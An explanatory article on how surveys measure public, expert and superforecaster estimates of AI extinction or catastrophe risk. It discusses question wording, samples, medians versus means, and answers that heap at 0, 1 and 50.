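# How likely do the public and experts think an AI catastrophe is?

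## What exactly is being estimated, and by whom?

Surveys on AI catastrophe collect people's estimates of how likely it is that artificial intelligence will kill everyone, kill a large part of humanity, or permanently take control of the future from humans. AI researchers have answered such questions since 2016 in a recurring poll, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, asked similar questions of specialists and experienced forecasters in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), and ran a public survey alongside it. By 2023 pollsters were also asking ordinary Americans. Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same experts, forecasters and members of the public.

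Published median and average estimates run from 1 in 30 million to about 50%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the question and in who answered it. This makes it hard to tell how far apart the public, experts and forecasters really are, and whether people formed their own views or worry mainly because experts, campaigners or AI companies told them to (the "elite-driven" claim).

### Outcomes and dates

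AI extinction means the death of all or nearly all humans, caused by AI. The XPT defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. It also had a lower threshold of more than 10% of humans dying within five years, according to a summary of its AI results by Rose Hadshar and the institute. This lower threshold is roughly what "AI catastrophe" means in this field. At today's population, it would mean more than 800 million deaths, a much larger share of humanity than the 3% or so killed in the Second World War.

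Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control over their future, but they need not die. The 2023 ESPAI, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), combined it with extinction in a single question about the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". Someone who thinks AI is much more likely to disempower people than to kill them all could consistently answer 20% to that question and close to zero to the XPT's extinction question. The median answer, 5%, is therefore an estimate for the two outcomes combined, though people often cite it as the probability that everyone dies.

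The same researchers also answered a vaguer question. They had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100% among long-run outcomes from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst category was again 5%. Respondents decided for themselves what else belonged in that category. The number is also conditional on such machines existing, so a researcher who doubts they ever will would have to scale it down to get an overall risk.

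The same people can give very different probabilities for the same year depending on which outcome they are asked about. In LEAP's ninth round, held in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. A single plane crash could meet that threshold. For AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050, the median expert gave 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. A newspaper could accurately report that these experts think an AI disaster is more likely than not, or that they put it at 1 in 100.

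Estimates of catastrophic risk depend on what counts as a catastrophe. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each carry at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years. LEAP's experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.08% and 1%. These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies set different thresholds. In the MIT study, either a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses could qualify.

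The questions also differ in their deadlines. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans about extinction within 10 and within 50 years. The XPT used 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the main ESPAI question has no date. Since risk accumulates, a later deadline can only raise a consistent person's estimate, and it may raise it a lot. The XPT forecasters' median for AI extinction was 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100.

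Adding a date doesn't always change the estimates much, though. When Grace and colleagues asked a separate random group of researchers the same question limited to the next 100 years, the median stayed at 5% and the mean was 14.4%, compared with 16.2% without the limit. Most respondents may think the danger falls within a century anyway, or they may skim past the date.

Survey estimates can differ widely even when the outcome and date are the same. AI Impacts, the research group behind ESPAI, compared public surveys on extinction by 2100 and found a median of 1% in one and 15% in another, a difference it attributed to framing.

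### Who answers

Most figures for the public come from online samples, often of people who have signed up to take surveys for pay. Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults this way in April 2023, and Elsey and Moss polled another 2,503 for the same organisation that June. Such samples never match the population exactly, so pollsters weight them. If people without a degree are half as common in the sample as in the population, each of their answers counts double. Weighting corrects only for the traits the pollster measured. If people who enjoy filling in surveys also think differently about technology, weighting won't correct for that.

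The institute's public samples are less typical of the public than their name suggests. For the XPT, it recruited several hundred people through Prolific, a site where researchers pay volunteers to take part in studies. Grace and colleagues describe them as college graduates. For LEAP, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, recruited about 1,400 people, largely from those who had stayed in earlier projects lasting several weeks. They then sought more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended with high school, because too few had joined. After weighting, the panel resembles the US population on the characteristics measured, but its median member spends 29 minutes on each survey, which most Americans would not do.

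*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows what can happen without such an effort. Before the event, the Harvard audience answered a version of the ESPAI question, and their mean was 50.5%. The wording differed a little, and they picked from ranges instead of writing a number, but the obvious explanation for the high mean is that they had chosen to come.

"Experts" also covers several different populations. The simplest case is ESPAI, for which Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues. Of those contacted, 2,778 (15%) took part, which is an ordinary response rate for a large expert survey but leaves the views of the other 85% unknown. The respondents know how AI systems work but, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, have no special skill at forecasting.

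LEAP's 339 experts are a broader group, with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of those who joined had ties to effective altruism, a movement about doing the most good in which AI risk is a prominent cause, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 8% of those who joined and 18% of those invited. Weighting the responses so that both groups matched their share of the invitations did not meaningfully change the results, which is somewhat reassuring.

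The XPT's 80 experts included specialists in nuclear weapons and disease, and only about 30 worked on AI. Its much-quoted expert figure for AI extinction, 3% by 2100, is the median of 29 people's forecasts. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted from the full report that about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

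Superforecasters are chosen for their record of accurate forecasts. Most of them finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, and others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The company Good Judgment Inc. keeps the list, and the institute recruits from it: 89 superforecasters took part in the XPT and 60 in LEAP. They showed their skill on questions such as who would win a foreign election or where the gold price would go, mostly less than two years ahead. It is an open question whether that skill carries over to a new technology and a horizon of eighty years.

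People also decline invitations for reasons that demographic tables don't show. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, recalled three superforecasters who turned down the XPT because they thought the risks weren't real and preferred to do crossword puzzles. So those who took part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. The most alarmed experts may have felt they had better things to do than spend 50 hours on a tournament. Karger worried less about that, since the XPT experts' figures resembled those in earlier expert surveys.

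### Medians, odds and ratios

A group's answers can be summarized by their median or their mean. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted from lowest to highest, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of respondents. If five people answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16%, almost the same as the 5% and 16.2% that Grace and colleagues found for their main question. If the most worried of the five changed 62% to 99%, the median would stay the same and the mean would rise above 23%. Using the median therefore protects against jokes and typing errors, but it also hides a minority who are seriously afraid. A mean well above the median is a sign that such a minority exists.

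Small probabilities are often easier to understand as odds. Strictly, odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so 1% is 1 to 99, but these surveys use the word for the simpler form "1 in 100". In that form, 3% is about 1 in 33, and 0.38% is about 1 in 263. Few people could make sense of 0.0000033%, which is 1 in 30 million. The choice of format can also affect people's estimates. The XPT's public sample gave a median of 2% for AI extinction by 2100, but the same people gave 1 in 30 million when the institute asked again in odds, next to a list of known small risks.

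The size of the disagreement between two groups also depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. In the XPT, the AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The difference is only 2.6 percentage points, which sounds like near-agreement, but the experts' figure is about eight times as high. For an AI catastrophe by 2100, the medians were 12% and 2.13%, a difference of about ten points but a ratio of less than six. The disagreement is therefore larger for catastrophe in percentage points but larger for extinction as a ratio.

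Which measure to use depends on the purpose, as Karger told Rodriguez. A cost-benefit analysis multiplies the probability by the size of the loss, so the ratio between two forecasts is also the ratio between their expected losses. With eight billion people alive, a 3% chance of extinction means 240 million expected deaths, and a 0.38% chance means about 30 million. The absolute level matters more if the aim is to keep the risk of catastrophe under some ceiling, say 5%. The superforecasters' estimate of that risk is already below 5%, while the experts' estimate is well above it.

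### The probability of something that can happen only once

An American's chance of dying by lightning, roughly 1 in 300,000, is a frequency calculated by counting deaths. The chance of extinction from AI can't be calculated this way, because it has never happened and can happen at most once. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the XPT, therefore treats the answers as subjective probabilities, meaning degrees of belief. A person who says 3% considers AI extinction about as likely as drawing a red ball at random from an urn with three red balls and 97 white ones. Another person may know all the same facts and say 0.38% without having made an arithmetic error.

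Some answers are still better than others. Degrees of belief have to fit together, so nobody can coherently give extinction a higher chance than the death of at least a tenth of humanity, or a catastrophe by 2050 a higher chance than one by 2100. Beyond consistency, the usual test is calibration, or whether events that a forecaster gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. Measuring calibration takes a great many questions.

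Whether AI causes human extinction by 2100 can be observed only once, so the outcome is a poor test of which forecast was better. Suppose somebody gives 3% and 0.38% even chances of being the better estimate. Survival to 2100 has a 97% chance under the higher estimate and a 99.6% chance under the lower, so if humanity survives, this person should move only from 50–50 to about 51–49 in favour of the lower. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. A hundred independent Earths would provide a stronger test, because the chance that all of them survived would be about 5% under the higher estimate and 68% under the lower.

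For the XPT's long-run questions, the institute tried a substitute called reciprocal scoring, in which it paid people partly for predicting what the other participants would answer. Those who did best at this tended to give lower risk estimates. But Hadshar notes that the superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

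The Forecasting Research Institute checked short-range forecasts on 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate and did much better than the public sample, but both groups underestimated AI progress. These results don't carry over easily to forecasts for 2100. Karger had already looked for short-run questions on which the most and least worried participants gave clearly different forecasts, and had found hardly any.

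## What probability do members of the public give?

Two large recent polls asked about human extinction from AI in words rather than numbers. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that in mid-2026, 27% of 3,008 registered US voters considered it likely. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reported that in October 2025, 25% of Australians believed AI presents a risk of human extinction within twenty years, up from 20% in 2023. Both figures are shares of people. A survey would have to ask for a number to measure how probable each person thinks extinction is.

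Some surveys in 2025 and 2026 asked for numerical probabilities, but the results are weak evidence of what the public at large thinks. The Harvard audience whose mean was 50.5% had come to a March 2026 event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had matched before-and-after answers from only 89 people. The question was also about the result of unimpeded AI development, so someone who expects governments to step in could answer 80% and still think the overall risk is small. LEAP's public panel also gives percentages, though these are most useful when compared with the experts' answers to the same questions.

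The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to make the public more aware of such risks, asked 300 Americans for a probability in December 2025. Its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* omits the answers on the grounds that many people would give a number, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as an extinction risk at all. The organisation prefers to ask people to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in a repeat survey in 2026. The organisation found that the probabilities people gave usually followed a similar trend, so those have probably risen too, but by an unknown amount.

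The surveys of 2018 and 2023 are therefore too old to quote as current opinion. They record what Americans said before AI became part of daily life for most of them. Researchers still use them, though. For example, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the ESPAI question in November 2026 and cited a June 2023 poll for comparison with the general public.

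### The poll of June 2023

The Rethink Priorities poll is the best numerical survey of the American public described here, because it had a large sample and asked about a clear outcome by a set date. On 2 and 3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked US adults how likely it was, as a percentage, that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15%, and the mean was higher, at 26%, because a minority gave very high answers.

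Of the 2,503 people from Prolific who started the survey, 2,407 consented, answered the questions and passed the attention checks. Rethink Priorities then adjusted the results using multilevel regression and poststratification. This method first uses the whole sample to estimate how age, sex, race, income, education, party and state are related to the answers. It then predicts an answer for each combination of traits, including combinations that may be missing from the sample, such as Republican women over 65 without a degree in a particular small state. Finally, it weights each prediction by the number of such people in the United States.

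An online poll can't reach people who are never online, but including them could not have changed the result much. About 7% of US adults said in 2021 that they never used the internet. The mean for all adults would have been about 24% if they had all answered 0%, and about 31% if they had all answered 100%. A second set of estimates that took account of how often people use the internet was also similar. The bigger worry is still people who are online but would never sign up to answer surveys for money.

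The questionnaire may also have pushed the numbers up. Rethink Priorities ran the poll mainly to find out what Americans thought of a statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had published a few days earlier. The statement, signed by prominent AI researchers and executives, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anyone who read it before giving a percentage had just learned that such people worry about AI extinction. Rethink Priorities warned that the answers could depend heavily on how it posed the question, and that people who answer in percentages may not understand what the percentages imply.

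### Earlier numbers

Six months before that poll, the Existential Risk Observatory had asked 500 American and Dutch adults on Prolific how likely, in percent, AI was to cause human extinction in the next century. It was testing news articles and videos about the danger, so each of ten groups of 50 answered the question, read or watched one item, and answered again. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* reports a mean of 13.5% before and 20.3% after. Only the first figure estimates what people thought when they arrived, and it represents Prolific's users more than either country. A reader of the study pointed out that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

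In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new media items. *AI X-risk in the News* reports that the mean estimate rose in all seven groups, by between about 4 and 11 percentage points. Participants probably didn't hold their first estimates very firmly if a single article or video could change them that much.

The answers from December 2022 are also hard to reconcile with each other. Before giving a percentage, people had listed the three causes of extinction they thought most likely, and only about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch had included AI. Someone who names three other causes and then gives AI 13.5% should put the total chance of extinction within a century at 54% or more, because each of the three should be at least as likely as AI and humanity can die out only once. Most people had probably never thought of AI as a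 way for humanity to end until the survey brought it up, and then produced a number for it, though some may really be that pessimistic.

In an online study from July 2018, 395 Americans estimated the chance of human extinction from any cause. They were recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and filled in the blank in a sentence of the form "There is a ___ percent chance that humans will be wiped out". The median was 1% for the next 50 years, 5% for the next 100 and 20% for the next 500. The means were 8%, 16% and 29%. Replacing "be wiped out" with "go extinct" for half of the participants made no difference. The 100-year and 500-year medians are fairly consistent, since a steady risk of 5% per century adds up to about 23% over five centuries.

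Extinction from all causes must be at least as likely as extinction from AI alone, yet the median estimate for all causes within a century was 5% in 2018, and the median for AI by 2100 was 15% in 2023. People may have become more worried between the polls, and the samples were different. Naming a particular danger in the question also makes people think about it, whereas people asked about extinction in general have to think of the dangers themselves.

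### What Zhang and Dafoe asked in 2018

The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 and published the results in 2019. Two of their questions are relevant, but only one was about likelihood.

The more famous question was about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Respondents had to suppose such machines could exist one day and say how they would affect humanity overall in the long run. According to Zhang and Dafoe's *Topline questionnaire*, 12% chose "Extremely bad, possibly human extinction". Another 22% expected the effect to be bad on balance, 27% good or extremely good, and 21% more or less neutral, while 18% didn't know.

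The 12% is the share of respondents who chose the answer that mentions extinction, not the probability the public gives to extinction. The researchers surveyed in ESPAI could divide 100% among similar outcomes, but Zhang and Dafoe's respondents had to choose one. A person who gave extinction a 30% chance and a good outcome 60% would presumably have chosen the good outcome, and the results would not show the 30%. The 12% could also overstate how many people expected extinction, because the answer only says "possibly" extinction. Someone who expected mass poverty or a dictatorship without extinction could reasonably have chosen it.

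The question that did ask for a likelihood was much broader. It asked how likely AI was to cause widespread harm, "intended or unintended", to humans, the economy and the environment within the next 10 years. The introduction defined a global risk as one that could have a significant negative impact on at least 10% of the world's population. Respondents chose from seven ranges, from less than 5% to more than 95%. Zhang and Dafoe's *Additional data analysis results* gives a mean of 45% among the 573 people who got this item. The median, excluding "I don't know" answers, falls in the range from 40% to 60%.

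A "significant negative impact" could be the loss of a job, so the 45% figure doesn't directly measure the perceived risk of mass death. When the same people judged how bad the event would be, 15% called it catastrophic and 28% called it moderate. AI's rank among other dangers is probably more informative than the 45% itself. Each respondent judged five dangers from a list of fifteen, and AI tied for last with synthetic biology. Natural disasters came first with 69%, and the spread of infectious diseases got 50%.

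The field has changed a lot since 2018, when the questionnaire included a short note explaining what OpenAI was and describing it as a nonprofit that seeks to develop safe AI.

| Survey | Date and sample | Outcome and period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | March 2026; 89 people who attended an event at Harvard | AI extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development is unimpeded | Mean 50.5% before the event |
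| Rethink Priorities | June 2023; 2,407 US adults from Prolific, adjusted to match the population | AI extinction by 2100 | Median 15%, mean 26% |
| Existential Risk Observatory | April 2023; 350 US adults from Prolific | AI extinction in the next century | Mean rose by about 4 to 11 points after one media item |
| Existential Risk Observatory | December 2022; 500 US and Dutch adults from Prolific | AI extinction in the next century | Mean 13.5% before one media item, 20.3% after |
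| Mechanical Turk study | July 2018; 395 US adults | Extinction from any cause in 50, 100 and 500 years | Medians 1%, 5% and 20%; means 8%, 16% and 29% |
| Zhang and Dafoe | 2018; 573 US adults from a sample of 2,000 | Widespread harm from AI within 10 years | Mean 45%, median between 40% and 60% |

### Why the numbers differ

The most obvious differences between the estimates arise because the questions described different outcomes. Zhang and Dafoe's 45% is for harm that people could survive, and the Harvard figure includes disempowerment. The mean also varied by outcome within the 2018 survey. It was 58% for a critical failure of AI systems that affects large numbers of people around the world, although such a failure sounds like just one of many ways for AI to do harm. However, "large numbers of people" can be fewer than a tenth of humanity, and a specific accident is easier to imagine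 than "harmful consequences".

Asking about extinction "by 2100" rather than "in the next century" can't explain much of the difference between survey results. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 15% chance by 2100, as seen from 2023, would equal a 19% chance over a full century. Over ten years, though, the same yearly risk would give only about a 2% chance. People's answers do vary somewhat with the period. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) reports that in an April 2023 poll, 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50.

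Some comparisons between surveys are wrong because they set one survey's mean against another's median. The mean estimate was 13.5% in December 2022 and 26% in June 2023, almost twice as high, for the same outcome and nearly the same period. The June 2023 survey is known for its median, 15%, which makes the two results look closer than they are.

At least four things changed between those two surveys. The later sample was entirely American, and Rethink Priorities adjusted it to match the population. The earlier respondents had just listed other ways for humanity to die out, which may have made AI seem less important, while the later ones were taking part in a poll about an expert warning. News about AI had also multiplied after ChatGPT launched at the end of November 2022. Between December 2022 and April 2023, the share of the Observatory's respondents who named AI as a likely cause of extinction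 rose from 7% to 12%, so some of the increase between the two surveys may be a real change of opinion. No survey changed one of these things and kept the others fixed, so we can't tell how much.

Differences between samples can't explain all of the spread. The XPT's public sample also came from Prolific, yet its median for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%. Those respondents were college graduates and answered before ChatGPT came out, but those differences seem too small to explain a median less than a seventh as high.

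### What the British named, and who worries more

A British survey can help check these percentages, although it didn't ask for probabilities. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to name the three things they thought most likely to wipe out humanity within a century. After weighting, 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% pandemics. Only 9% named AI, about the same share as natural disasters, while 25% named asteroids and other cosmic events.

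More people choose AI when they see it on a list. In a 2023 YouGov poll that gave Britons a list of possible causes, about 17% picked AI or robots. Fewer people picked climate change from YouGov's list (38%) than named it in the open question (58%), so a list doesn't raise the figure for every cause. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible once it is mentioned, or that they do think of it but are afraid of looking silly. Either explanation would help explain why Americans gave a median estimate of 15% in 2023, when few of them would have brought up AI themselves.

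Most of the evidence on which groups give higher probabilities comes from related questions. In the American poll of June 2023, people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, although a majority in every age group agreed. Zhang and Dafoe found in 2018 that women, people between 38 and 72, and people without a college degree were less keen on developing AI, while Democrats and people with programming experience were keener. These differences were modest, between about 0.16 and 0.30 standard deviations. Wariness about AI is also a poor guide to beliefs about extinction, since a person can oppose AI because of jobs or privacy and still think the idea of extinction ridiculous.

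In Britain, men mentioned AI somewhat more often than women, but the gap was small enough that it could be due to chance, and education made no clear difference. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to name AI more often than other voters did, which surprised Rethink Priorities because the party's manifesto had not raised the subject. Respondents could give only three answers, and Reform voters were much less likely to name climate change, which may have left them room to name AI.

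## How are the public's estimates distributed?

In the June 2023 poll, the most common answer was about 1%, but the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. These figures differ so much because many answers were close to zero, while a long tail of others were much higher. Rethink Priorities also estimated that 13% of US adults would say there is no chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and warned that the average "may give a somewhat misleading impression" of what the public thinks.

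These figures also imply that the upper half of answers averaged at least about 41%. Among 100 adults, the answers would add up to 2,600 percentage points, since the mean is 26%. Of the 50 people with the lowest answers, 13 answered 0 and the other 37 gave at most 15%, so together they account for no more than 555 points. The upper 50 must account for the remaining 2,045 or more, an average of about 41% each. If the lower half averaged 5%, which seems plausible with so many answers around 1%, the upper half averaged 47%.

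### Zeros, ones and round numbers

*Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a July 2018 study of extinction from any cause, reports how many of its 395 participants gave particular answers.

| Answer | Next 50 years | Next 100 years | Next 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0% | 34% | 20% | 7% |
| Between 0% and 1% | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Exactly 1% | 19% | 12% | 9% |
| Above 1% but below 50% | 36% | 51% | 51% |
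| 50% or more | 6% | 13% | 30% |

More than a third of participants put the chance of extinction in the next 100 years at 1% or less, while 13% put it at 50% or more. Those 13% account for at least 6.5 percentage points of the 16% mean, or two-fifths of it. AI researchers' answers also have a long tail. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of their answers to the ESPAI question ranged from 0% to 70%.

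Hardly anybody gave an answer between 0% and 1%. A person who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 has to type 0.1, and most such people probably typed 0 or 1 instead. This piling up of answers on round numbers is called heaping. Typing 1 overstates a belief of 1 in 1,000 by a factor of 10, and a belief of 1 in a million by a factor of 10,000.

It is hard to know what people at the bottom of the scale really believe. The 2018 study also asked participants how confident they were in each estimate, on a slider from 0 to 100. For the 100-year estimate, the median confidence was 65 and the most common answer was 100. That surprised the author, who had interviewed a few people beforehand and found them very unsure. A reader of the study suggested that some people may type 1% because it feels like the bottom of the scale, then report high confidence because they are certain that extinction is very unlikely.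 But 49 participants commented, unprompted, that they rarely or never think about human extinction.

At higher values, people favour multiples of five and ten. The most common estimate for the next 500 years was 10%, which 48 people gave. Because of this rounding, economists who use such data often treat an answer as a range. *What can we learn from the fifties?* (Gouret, 2015) describes a model in which an answer of 20% can mean anything from 15% to 25%, an answer of 5% anything from 2.5% to 7.5%, and some answers of 50% anything from 0% to 100%.

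### When "50" means "I don't know"

The special treatment of 50 goes back to surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer or smoking. The answers had a bump at 50, which seemed far too high for such events. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, ran two studies to find out why. The bump appeared when people had to come up with their own number and vanished when they could choose from a scale marked with the possible answers. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin concluded that some people write 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", in the everyday sense of having no idea.

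Researchers have since tested this in several ways, most simply by asking people whether they know the chances. *Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether they had given a good estimate or didn't know the chances. People who answered 50% were more likely than others to say they didn't know. Those with less education and weaker number skills answered 50% more often, apparently because they more often didn't know. Estimates from people who said they didn't know also fitted the facts less well, as they were more weakly correlated with age, illnesses and visits to specialists.

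The Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey, used a similar follow-up in 2008. If someone gave a 50% chance that an investment in shares would gain value over the next year, the interviewer asked whether they thought a rise and a fall were about equally likely or they were just unsure. The analysts left out the people who were unsure.

Another way to test whether an answer of 50% is a real estimate is to check if it is consistent with the person's other answers. Gouret used a survey from 1999 to 2001 in which Americans imagined putting $1,000 into a mutual fund. They gave the lowest and highest amounts it might be worth a year later, and then the percent chance that it would be worth more than certain sums. Someone who says the lowest possible value is $600 should be almost certain that the fund will be worth more than $500. If they say 50%, they probably have no real estimate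 in mind. At least 65% of the 50s in that survey carried no information by this test.

Gouret also found that 50s made up at most 70% of the uninformative answers. Most of the rest were other multiples of five and ten. Deleting every 50 would therefore discard some real beliefs and still leave many uninformative answers. In *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) looked into redistributing the surplus 50s among the other numbers instead.

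The answer format also affects people's estimates. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) randomly assigned a representative Dutch sample either to type a number or to mark a point on a line from 0% to 100%. People who used the line answered 0%, 50% or 100% less often, especially if they had weak number skills. So some of the zeros in surveys with a blank box may also result from the format.

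We don't know how many people in the AI polls wrote 50 to mean "no idea", but we can calculate how much they could have affected the results. If all of the 13% who gave 50% or more for the next century in 2018 had typed exactly 50 for that reason, excluding them would lower the mean from 16% to about 11% and leave the median above 1%. In the June 2023 poll, if as many as a fifth of adults had done the same, excluding them would lower the mean from 26% to 20%. That is a big change, but there would still have to be many high answers among the rest to produce a mean of 20%.

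Answers of 50% are also harder to dismiss for AI than for breast cancer. Doctors know roughly how many women die of breast cancer, so 50% is plainly wrong. Nobody has such a figure for AI, and the estimates from well-known people that Rethink Priorities cited ranged from 2% to more than 90%. Some people who answer 50% may really think the odds are even.

### Which summary to use

Suppose ten people give the answers 0, 1, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 50 and 90. The table shows five ways to summarize them, with and without the two 50s.

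| Summary | All ten | Without the 50s |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22.8% | 16% |
| Median | 7.5% | 3% |
| Mode (commonest answer) | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds, with 0 replaced by 0.1% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Share of people above 10% | 40% | 25% |

Removing the two people who answered 50 more than halves the median, because the middle answers in this small group are far apart. Removing them also assumes that people who don't know would otherwise have answered like the other eight. If we keep the 50s but count each as anything from 0 to 100, and allow for normal rounding in the other answers, the mean could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Nearly all of that range comes from the two 50s.

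The mean is the probability you would end up with, on average, if you picked one of the ten at random and adopted that person's view. It is the right number for calculating an expected loss if you trust everyone equally. That is a strong assumption in a public poll, where a few high answers can make up most of the total and some of the people who gave them may have had no number in mind.

The median, or middle answer, can be unstable when about half of the answers are tiny. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg ran several surveys on Mechanical Turk about extinction within 50 years. According to *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, two of them, with the same wording and more than 200 people each, gave medians of 1% and 0.00001%. The means across his surveys ranged only from 11% to 18%. Participants chose from a list with six options below 1%, so a few more very low answers could move the median a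 long way down the list, while the high answers kept the mean high.

Forecasters sometimes combine estimates with the geometric mean of odds. With ten estimates, you turn each probability into odds, so that 50% becomes 1 to 1, multiply the odds, take the tenth root and convert the result back into a probability. This method gives a move from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 about as much weight as a move from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, whereas the smaller move barely changes the ordinary mean. It therefore suits groups whose members have thought carefully about the difference between small probabilities.

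This method has a serious problem when applied to the public's estimates, because a single 0 makes the whole product zero and a single 100% makes the odds infinite. An analyst can replace the 0 with a small number, but the result depends on the number chosen. In the example, replacing the 0 with 1 in 1,000 gives 7.6%, replacing it with 1 in a million gives 3.9%, and leaving that person out gives 11.8%. Because 13% of Americans answered 0, the choice of replacement would have a large effect on the public's result.

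The share of people whose estimates are above some level is more useful to a politician who wants to know how many voters take the danger seriously. If that level is a round number that many people choose, the wording has to be exact. In the example, 40% of people gave more than 10%, but 50% gave 10% or more. In the June 2023 poll, about half of adults gave more than 15%, so at least that many would have been above 10%.

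A headline about the typical American's view should use the median, ideally with the share who said 0 and the share who said 50% or more. A comparison of two groups should use medians for both, as the Forecasting Research Institute does for LEAP. The mode is the least helpful of the five for most purposes, since it depends heavily on rounding and a small minority can produce it. But when Rethink Priorities announced its findings to the press in September 2023, it put the most common estimate, about 1%, first and gave the median (15%) and mean (26%) in the next sentence. A reporter could have accurately quoted any of the three. Rethink Priorities recommended showing the whole distribution.

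### Is there one public or several?

The public may not divide into separate groups of people who dismiss the idea, people who are unsure and people who are convinced that the risk is high. The cluster of estimates near 0, the bump at 50 and the long tail seem to fit these three groups, but a single population could produce much the same distribution.

Suppose people's beliefs form a bell curve on a log-odds scale, where each tenfold change in the odds is an equal step, with a median of 15% and a mean of 26%, as in the June 2023 poll. If everyone then rounded to a whole percentage, the most common answer would be 1%, as Rethink Priorities found, and about a fifth of people would be above 50%. The curve fits less well at the bottom, where fewer than 5% of people would round down to 0, compared with the poll's estimate of 13%.

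The extra zeros may come from a separate group of people who reject the whole idea, or from people who think the chance is 1% or 2% and write 0 to mean "practically none". Sceptics' reasons suggest that they are a mixed group. Moss and Sleegers (2023), in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, asked people why they disagreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority. The most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems such as climate change were more important. Only 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, while 9% said AI would stay under human control and 8% said it was not a threat yet.

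About 26% of Americans disagreed with the statement, so those who gave disbelief in extinction as a reason would be about 6% of adults, half the share who answered 0. The true share could be higher, because respondents didn't have to mention every reason they had. Still, many people who answer 0 may have other objections, or may agree that the risk should be a priority.

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) offers more direct evidence that the public divides into distinct groups. It applied latent class analysis, which looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers, to a 2024 national probability sample of Americans. Four groups fit the answers best: "Concerned Pragmatists" (43%), "Extreme Alarm" (29%), "Moderate Skeptics" (17.5%) and "AI Ambivalent" (11%). The "Moderate Skeptics" distrust AI rather than dismiss its dangers. Even the least worried group, the "AI Ambivalent",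 was uncertain rather than enthusiastic.

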